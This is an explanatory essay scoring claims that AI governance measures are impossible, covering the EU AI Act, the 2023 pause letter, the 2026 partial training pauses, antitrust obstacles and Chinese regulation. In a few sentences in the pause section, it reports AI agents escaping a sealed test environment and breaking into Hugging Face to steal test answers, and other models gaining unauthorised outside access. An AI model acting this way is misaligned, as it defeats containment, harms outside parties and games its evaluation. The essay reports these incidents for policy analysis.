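# How well impossibility claims in AI governance have held up

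## What counts as an impossibility claim, and how to score one

AI governance means making rules for artificial intelligence through national laws, treaties, controls on the chip trade, and companies' published promises about their own conduct. People often say that a particular rule is impossible. In November 2023, talks over the European Union's AI Act deadlocked. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance". Negotiators agreed on a text the next month, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

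An impossibility claim is a dated statement that governments or companies cannot or will not adopt a governance measure, that they will not obey it, or that it will not work. People act on these claims when they decide how to reduce the danger from advanced AI. There are not enough people or money for everything, so they have to choose between, say, research on making models safe, lobbying for a law, and working out how a treaty would function. Calling an option impossible rules it out before anyone has asked how much good it would do. A feasibility argument concludes that an option should be dropped or ranked lower because nobody can carry it out. In a 2022 essay, Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, complained that people worried about AI had reached that conclusion too quickly about slowing AI down.

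Most of the disputed measures concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers train these models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute. Governance proposals often focus on compute because it depends on physical chips, which cost money, fill buildings, draw electricity and come from a handful of suppliers. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Mistral in France is smaller, but it played a large part for its size in the AI Act talks. The governments that matter most are those of the United States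 (where individual states, above all California, also pass AI laws), China, and the European Union, where the Commission proposes laws and both the Parliament and the Council of member governments must agree to them.

### Adoption, compliance and effect

A pause, for example, is a temporary stop to training frontier models, by one company, several companies or whole countries. It can fail because nobody agrees to it, because some parties agree and then cheat, or because everyone stops training on schedule and the danger arrives anyway, perhaps because developers get more capability out of the models they already have. A speaker who calls a pause impossible might therefore be denying adoption, compliance or effect, and different evidence bears on each. A signed text settles adoption, while inspections, leaks and customs seizures bear on compliance. Effect is the hardest to judge because it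 depends on what would have happened without the pause, so a claim about effect can remain defensible after almost any run of events.

People switch between these kinds of claim in the middle of an argument. Suppose someone says that Washington will never impose export controls on AI chips (rules that require a licence to sell listed goods, here chips and chipmaking machines, to certain countries). After Washington imposes them, the same person says that smugglers will get round them. That may well be right, but it is a new claim about compliance, with a new date, and the old claim about adoption is still wrong.

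It also helps to record the obstacle the speaker sees. It may be technical, such as the lack of a good method of verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Political obstacles include votes, lobbying and governments that want something else. The IAPP reported that France and Germany pushed back against the AI Act's rules in 2023, arguing that home-grown firms such as Mistral would suffer. A legal obstacle exists when a government lacks the power to act, for instance because of preemption, where a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws. Under strategic rivalry, each side might accept a limit if the other did, but expects the other to race ahead.

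Real objections mix these, but the distinction is useful because the obstacles are removed in different ways. An invention can remove a technical obstacle for good. An election or a scandal can shift a political one within weeks, and the next election can shift it back. Courts or legislatures have to remove legal obstacles. Overcoming rivalry usually requires two governments to act at about the same time. So "impossible, because we have no way to check" and "impossible, because China would never" should be separate entries even when they are about the same treaty.

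### The rules

Scoring a claim starts with recording the speaker, the date, the exact proposition, the horizon and the strength of the wording. The horizon is the date, stated by the speaker or implied by the context, by which an observer can judge the claim. The claim failed if what the speaker ruled out had happened by that date, and held if the date passed without it happening. It failed in part if the speaker ruled out several things and only some of them happened. A claim is still open if its horizon lies ahead, and untestable if no event could settle it, usually because the speaker never defined the key word.

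Much of this comes from people who scored predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They count negative predictions because they define a prediction as anything that narrows what we expect. If you accept that perpetual motion is impossible, for example, you stop expecting a future full of perpetual motion machines. They then try to reduce each prediction to something an observer could check, taking care "not to weaken or strengthen a reviled or favored argument". They cite Schopenhauer's satirical advice to win disputes by broadening your opponent's claim and narrowing your own.

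People in AI governance are strongly tempted to exaggerate impossibility claims they want to refute and to soften their own claims after they fail. A supporter of a pause might turn "there will be no global pause this decade" into "nobody will ever restrain AI companies" and refute that instead. An opponent who said a law could not pass might remember, once it has passed, saying only that it would be hard.

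Armstrong and Sotala sometimes replace an impossibility claim with a milder one. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring statement that it is unable to prove. They recast this as the prediction that self-reference "will be an issue with advanced AI". That is a sensible way to preserve an insight, but it is a poor basis for scoring, which has to test the claim the speaker made.

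The speaker's name goes into the record so that a reader can see who had inside knowledge or something to gain, but rank earns no discount. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, expert dates for the arrival of AI looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. (Dating an invention and reading a parliament are different skills, so experts on legislation may do better. That is a reason to check them, too.)

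Calling something undesirable or difficult does not count as calling it impossible. An official who says a pause would hand the lead to a rival is arguing against a pause without predicting whether one will happen. Most doubts expressed by journalists don't count either. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, published in Fortune on 27 November, Meyer (2023) wrote that the AI Act was faltering in its final stages. The doubt was fair, since negotiators left a meeting that same day without any progress on the disputed part, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. But serious doubt about an outcome allows that it may still happen, so the Act's later passage does not refute Meyer.

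The same rules apply to optimistic claims. Meyer also reported that EU leaders were hoping to finish the following week, but a hope doesn't count as a prediction of success, just as a doubt doesn't count as a prediction of failure. Predictions that a measure would succeed form a comparison group, and the failure rate of impossibility claims is hard to interpret without one. For example, if a third of impossibility claims turn out wrong but so do two thirds of predictions of success, the pessimists have been more reliable.

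### How much "impossible" and "unlikely" rule out

Strength of wording needs more care than the other entries, because people take the same word to mean different probabilities. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent asked his CIA colleagues to agree on a few expressions of odds and use them consistently. His 1964 scale, reproduced in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, puts "impossible" at 0% and "virtually impossible" at about 7%, with a range of 2 to 12%. It lists "unlikely" in the 40 to 60% band, alongside "chances about even", which few readers today would guess. In a later study, 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's numbers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", but ignored the scale and assigned their own probabilities.

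Newer surveys ask the public what the phrases mean. The Illinois page reports a 2019 poll of 123 people, mainly undergraduates. For *CAPphrase*, Kucharski ran a much bigger online quiz. People compared pairs of phrases, then gave each of 19 phrases, shown in random order, a number from 0 to 100. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of the quiz's 5,174 respondents, most of them native English speakers and well educated.

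| Phrase | Kent's scale | University of Illinois poll, median | Kucharski's quiz, median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | not asked | not asked | – |
| Almost no chance | – | 2% | 2% | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | – | 5% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Improbable | 40–60% | 10% | 10% | 1–30% |
| Unlikely | 40–60% | 20% | 20% | 5–30% |

The medians in the two surveys agree to the percentage point, but one respondent in ten put "highly unlikely" at 20% or more. Context also changes the averages. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people, over half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what the writers meant. "Unlikely" averaged 29% in those sentences and 22% when people judged the phrase on its own. In an earlier study they cite, which used sentences from climate reports, it averaged 44%.

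Wintle and colleagues also found that people disagreed more about negative phrases than about positive ones. The standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". One explanation they offer is that people notice events that happen, and so get little practice at calibrating words for events that don't. When the official range was printed in brackets beside the word, readers' ranges overlapped it by 66% on average, compared with 32% for readers who saw words alone. Almost nobody who makes impossibility claims about AI gives a number with them.

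The evidence on "impossible" is thinner, since neither Kucharski nor Wintle and colleagues asked about it, but it points to a figure near zero. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, gathered average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies and found only modest variation for most of them. The exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared 19 language models with that collection, asking each model ten times for a number for each of eleven expressions. Like people, the models put "impossible" close to zero, with hardly any variation, but they gave higher numbers than people did for "unlikely" and "improbable". Anyone who sorts claims with a language model should allow for this difference. People split between reading "possible" as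 near zero and reading it as near fifty percent, so an optimist in the comparison group who says only that a treaty is possible has made almost no prediction to score.

Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, and a speaker with perfect judgement calls ten unrelated measures unlikely. On average two of them will happen anyway, and the chance that at least one does is about 89%. If the same speaker calls ten measures impossible, and means 1%, the chance of even one miss is under 10%. Even a good forecaster should therefore expect a few failures among claims worded as "unlikely", but a few among claims worded as "impossible", "cannot" or "no chance" suggest overconfidence. For this reason, the record keeps the weaker wording where a speaker used it, and failures of those claims count for less.

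A careful scorer would leave Zenner's remark out of any tally, even though its subject and time horizon are clear. It concerned adoption, and the obstacle was political. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November and reports that negotiators wanted to finish by 6 December, ahead of the Parliament's dissolution for the 2024 elections. The odds he gave are harder to score. He was wrong if he meant 0%, but if he meant 10%, he may have judged the odds well and seen the one case in ten come up. He was also describing, the following Wednesday, what he would have said on the Friday.

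### Three traps

An undated "never" can be refuted but not confirmed. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer's remark about the 247, an airliner that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." One larger plane refuted him, but no length of time without one could have proved him right. An undated claim is also more likely to fail than one covering a few years, even when both rest on the same understanding of politics. If a law has a 3% chance of passing in any given year, "it won't pass in the next four years" comes true about 89% of the time, while "it will never pass", judged after fifty years, survives only about 22% of the time.

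When a claim has no stated time limit, a scorer can look for one in the context. Someone who argues against campaigning for a pause now because a pause is impossible is talking about the next few years, so the claim can be scored once those years have passed. If the context implies no time limit, the claim stays open unless an event refutes it, in which case it counts as a failure but is given little weight.

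Another problem is that people retell the refuted claims and forget the correct ones. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky both warn against trusting experts who call a technology impossible, and both rely on the same few stories. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agreed with the warning but rechecked the stories. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", four years before he was running one, but when a colleague asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Wilbur Wright's forecast that men would not fly for fifty years is known from a speech he gave in 1908, years after he had flown. Aird also looked up two entries from a popular list of scientists who dismissed flight and found a source for only one.

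Aird argues that people who went looking for expert blunders and found four would probably have found four whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so the four examples are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. Commenters made one strong objection, which is that a privately reasonable forecast does the same damage as a wrong one if it is worded so badly that listeners draw the wrong conclusion. That is a good reason to score the words a speaker used rather than the number they may have had in mind, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem. Correct claims, such as an official's prediction that a bill would die in committee, rarely get retold. The only defence is to collect claims measure by measure, from sources written at the time, and to include the dull ones that held.

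Impossibility claims can also influence the outcomes they predict. In one of Aird's cases, Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and his confidence so annoyed Leo Szilard that Szilard went looking for a way to produce it. I suspect claims about governance more often discourage people from trying. If funders believe a treaty is impossible, they won't pay anyone to draft one, and there will be no treaty. A claim scored as "held" may therefore have held because people believed it.

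The last trap is a measure that passes in such a weak form that both sides say they were right. In November 2023 the AI Act talks were stuck on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed graduated rules for them, and Agence Europe reported that France, Germany and Italy were opposed. If negotiators had saved the Act by dropping those rules altogether, the claim "there will be no AI Act" would have failed, but "the EU will not bind the makers of foundation models" would have held.

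Company promises raise the same difficulty. Suppose a critic says that AI companies will never accept limits, and the companies then publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which risks they test for and what they will do if a test shows danger. Whether the critic was wrong depends on whether a policy that the company can rewrite counts as a limit, and that has to be judged by what the critic said at the time. If the critic ruled out any written commitment, the claim failed. If the critic spoke of binding limits, a policy that the company can change at will does not refute the claim. If the critic said only "meaningful" limits and never explained what would qualify, the claim is untestable.

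## Pausing the training of the most capable models

The best-known proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. It came out in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

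The institute gave more details on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause would not affect other AI research or existing products, and would apply only to the very few companies able to train such models. A limit on training compute could determine which training runs to pause. The staff answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short. As a precedent, they cited biologists who halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and then agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. They also believed that the AI companies would like a pause but kept training because their competitors did.

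### "Cannot" and "should not" in 2023

Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy and technology at TUM in Munich, made the plainest impossibility claim. In *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help*, an interview TUM published on 3 April 2023, he called it "impossible to enforce such a moratorium on a global level", and equally impossible to introduce within six months the rules the letter asked for.

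He said the rules would not be adopted within a stated period. He was right, and the letter's organisers had already conceded the point when they wrote in their own answers that setting up the wider oversight would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Even the EU's AI Act, which Gasser thought a better approach and which was already well advanced, needed about sixteen more months.

In his remark about enforcement, he denied that developers would comply with a moratorium, and it is harder to credit him with a success on that claim. Nobody adopted a global moratorium, so compliance was never tested. The pause the letter proposed may not have needed worldwide enforcement either. If only a handful of companies could train a model beyond GPT-4 in 2023, a six-month pause needed the cooperation of those companies and perhaps two or three governments. Worldwide enforcement becomes necessary if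 a pause lasts long enough for others to become able to train such models.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, raised a similar worry that week. Pringle (2023), in *It won't solve the challenges*, quoted him asking "would every country in the world agree to stop". This question does not rule out such an agreement. He added that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, which is a claim about the effect of a pause. By May he was saying that pausing only the "good guys" would probably hurt them. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, summarised this as an argument that a moratorium was unlikely to succeed, but Gates's own words are about whether to pause, so a scorer should not attribute the reporter's summary to him.

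Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, were both scathing about the proposed pause, but they mostly argued that it should not happen, rather than that it could not. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported that Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because only governments could enforce one, and he thought such intervention would set an awful precedent. His objection assumes that some companies would not keep to a pause unless governments forced them to. Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?* quoted a tweet in which LeCun joked about the Catholic Church demanding a six-month moratorium on the printing press in 1440. He was suggesting that the Church would have been foolish to ask, and made no prediction about whether anyone would have obeyed.

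Other critics hedged. Tim Hwang, who ran a company that sells regulatory data, told Meyer it was "somewhat impractical" to tell an industry to stop making money. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying she was "not sure there is a single plug". The investor Daniel Petre was categorical only about China and Russia, which he said would never stop. Most critics in the spring of 2023 thought a pause was a bad idea rather than impossible. Meyer made the most accurate forecast, writing on 30 March that it didn't sound like a moratorium was coming soon.

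### The forum debate

In September 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. All the participants thought AI was dangerous. But according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause the letter proposed, though many of the participants had signed it.

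Their reasons concerned the effects of a pause. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so they could comply without giving anything up. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and when it ended companies would use them to train far stronger models in one jump, a danger known as compute overhang. Careful companies would also be more likely to comply, and so would lose ground to careless ones. Preparation time also matters for scoring, because a company may go months between large training runs for reasons of its own. Such a gap counts as a pause only if the company held back training it would otherwise have done.

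Supporters of a pause preferred other designs. Some wanted the leading company to wait until dangerous capabilities were close and then spend its lead on safety research, others wanted a halt until governments had set up a regulator, and a few wanted to stop altogether. A commenter named Gerald Monroe argued against all of these, citing nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite the danger. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, quoted and rejected the claim that a full moratorium "isn't going to happen without a series of extremely improbable events happening simultaneously". He pointed to arms treaties that worked and to the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy ozone. He came to think that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, but not as unlikely as Monroe claimed.

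Matthew Barnett (2023) worried about the opposite in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He saw three ways this could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became a phase-out. Or regulators might make the rules so strict that nobody could comply, which is roughly how Barnett explains why American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. He argued that a temporary AI pause would tend to last because nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe, and because the jump in capability expected when the pause ended would grow every year.

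He meant this as a warning. He thought a long pause would eventually require something like a global police state, because the cost of training keeps falling. The price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, to eleven times its old level, it would take three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, to cancel the increase. Barnett also cites an estimate, from computer vision, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months. If that pace continued through the ban, the two trends together would cancel the increase in about two years.

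So Barnett considers adoption fairly likely but is deeply pessimistic about long-run compliance. Alexander doubted that a ban would get as far as a police state, since he expected voters to abandon it once it interfered with their laptops. He also noted, however, that people a century ago would have said California couldn't stop most house building without a police state, and the state has more or less done so without one.

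### What happened next

No laboratory paused in 2023. Nicholas Felstead, who studies competition law and AI, explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that none could be confident the others would follow. As late as February 2026, the trend was away from pausing. That month, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

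On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that might soon design their own successors. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. "None of this is necessarily impossible in principle," it wrote, citing the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but verification of that kind took decades to build. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would achieve much less. The Council on Foreign Relations' commentary on the essay, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, included a response headed "Why the AI race can't slow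 down".

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a test. A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Its only request was that Washington back international work on the technology and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

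The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) gave the first count of signatures, and the total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the statement in early August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. An early tally, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), showed that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

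Some critics asked why China would wait, and others suspected large companies of trying to shut out smaller ones. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, thought the statement was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring.

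Sinofsky's jibe is about whether one company can stop alone, and people on the other side overstated their case as they retold it. The statement says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) went further, describing a consensus that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, went further still and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training.

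OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI acted partly because of the breach and partly because it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Astra had played no part in the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

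Anthropic had said on 14 August that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had paused some training. Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents, after a testing partner mistakenly left an internet connection open, and a government institute had then reported another case from its own tests. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitor that could block an escape attempt, and most of that training had resumed by the time of the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that the company also wanted the time to strengthen its test environments.

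OpenAI restarted its big training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra soon afterwards. Barnett had expected a temporary halt to drag on because nobody can prove a model safe. OpenAI's halt ended within weeks because the company both set the standard and judged whether it had met it, so the episode tells us little about what a government would do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but called them "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and wanted pacing that others could predict and check (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause," arguing that China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

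### Whether competitors may lawfully stop together

OpenAI and Anthropic each acted on their own. A joint pause faces a legal obstacle that separate pauses avoid. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

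The risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others. The other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If every company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A signed contract to pause is very risky. Companies could instead each hire the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses, which is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still cut another company's output. Binding commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

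A public safety argument may not work as a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Even companies that expected to win could face years of litigation, with triple damages if they lost. In April 2026 the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that collaboration between AI companies was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that fear of such scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models in 2025.

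There are decent replies to this. A court might be more lenient with a pause triggered by a safety test than it was with the engineers, because most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not its customers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could specify in new guidance when they would weigh a safety pause on its merits. Congress could remove most of the difficulty by requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that antitrust policy can accommodate safety cooperation without giving up its core principles.

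Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. If Felstead is right about the law, the plaintiffs' main problem will be proving that the companies agreed to anything. But the companies have to defend themselves in court even if the plaintiffs can't prove it, which is the deterrent he described.

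Felstead writes that antitrust law "might" prevent a joint pause, which is a fair warning about a legal obstacle but not an impossibility claim.

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Speaker and date | What it concerns | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moratorium is coming soon | Meyer, March 2023 | Adoption | Held |
| Only governments could enforce a moratorium | Ng, March 2023 | Compliance | Still open |
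| Nobody can enforce a global moratorium | Gasser, April 2023 | Compliance | Held, but nobody tried |
| Nobody can bring in the letter's rules within six months | Gasser, April 2023 | Adoption | Held |
| No full moratorium without several extremely improbable events | Monroe, 2023 | Adoption | Still open |
| Restrictions will delay advanced AI by over ten years (10–50% chance) | Barnett, September 2023 | Adoption (comparison group) | Still open |
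| No individual actor is willing to stop alone | Gao, July 2026 | Adoption | Failed in part |

The claim that an industry-wide six-month pause would not happen has clearly held. A critic of the 2023 letter would naturally have been thinking of the end of that year, and no company paused in 2023. The claim still holds if the deadline is extended to December 2026, because the only pauses in 2026 were partial ones at two companies that lasted weeks.

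However, the critics' reasons were barely tested. Gasser expected enforcement to fail, Petre expected China and Russia to carry on, and Felstead later worried about the courts. The 2023 pause never reached any of those obstacles because the American companies did not agree to it. The letter's failure therefore doesn't show that a treaty with China would fail, or that nobody could police one.

The other claim, that no leading company will stop training while rivals continue, failed in part. OpenAI stopped an important kind of training on its most advanced models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, without any agreement that others would do the same. Anthropic's partial pause may have overlapped with OpenAI's, but by early September Nolan counted only those two companies as having paused. Google and Meta had announced nothing similar. The claim was wrong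 if it means that competition will stop any company from holding back frontier training on its own.

A defender could reply that both companies were repairing a security failure, not giving up a lead for the good of the world. That is partly right, and these two pauses alone are not grounds to expect a longer unilateral one. But Gao's words were about willingness to stop, and OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The usual argument about racing also leaves out some of the pressures on a company to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers.

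The pauses can't be credited to "Pacing the Frontier" either, at least not the start of OpenAI's, although some people in the industry read them that way. OpenAI says it paused parts of its frontier work immediately after the breach, which it had disclosed a week before the statement appeared.

Both pauses were partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on its products, and Anthropic limited its pause to the environments it considered riskier. The strict version of the claim, that no leading company will halt all its frontier training while its rivals continue, has held so far.

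## What China would do: agreeing to limits and regulating its own companies

OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier training over the summer, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on 8 September 2026 that the country could not pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios).

People who argue this way usually believe that China would never agree to limits on AI, and that it would not restrain its own AI industry even if it did. These beliefs support each other, since a government that lets its companies do as they like has little reason to negotiate. But each belief needs its own evidence, because a country can regulate strictly at home and refuse every treaty, or sign a treaty and let its companies ignore it.

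### The claims on record

American officials doubted China's word well before 2026. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because Chinese and Russian commitments "likely would be empty ones". In May 2023 John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the six-month pause, saying "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas". The investor Daniel Petre had said that spring that China and Russia would never stop. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) disagreed with what she called "the prevailing assumption", that cooperating with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible.

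Sherman and Bessent were both arguing against a unilateral pause, which hardly anyone proposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a negotiated pause and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead during a unilateral one. The post quotes the activist group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that includes China. It also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at the pause protests, who says he concentrates on America because China "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating". Washington has not asked whether China would accept a mutual pause, which is a separate question.

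China has reasons both to accept a freeze and to refuse one. The supporter in the dialogue argues that China is losing the race and so has more to gain from a freeze. That argument holds if Chinese leaders expect to stay behind. If they expect to catch up, a freeze would lock in the American lead, and Beijing is alert to that possibility. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development in September, the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media described it as fearmongering meant to help America. Donald Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China.

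It is harder to find a named person saying outright that China will not regulate its AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in April 2018 that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, or they would fall behind Chinese competitors under different rules. In July 2025 Trump argued that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article and book they train on, and added that "China's not doing it". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, citing cheaper energy and looser regulation.

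Zuckerberg, Trump and Huang were all comparing the two countries' rules, not making impossibility claims, and a comparison can be right even if China regulates a good deal. The absolute version, that China would not restrain the industry, is mostly an unstated premise. It still deserves a score because many arguments against regulation at home depend on it, but that score should not be attributed to the three men.

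### What Chinese law requires

China had binding rules on algorithms before ChatGPT existed. Since March 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms (the software that decides which videos, news or products a user sees) have had to let users switch the recommendations off, and may not use the algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion must also register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Registration includes a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment of its risks. In August 2022 the regulator published its first list of registered algorithms, which had 30 entries, including products of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

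Further rules took effect in January 2023 and cover "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters images, voices and text. Providers must verify users' identities, and anyone who edits a person's face or voice needs that person's consent.

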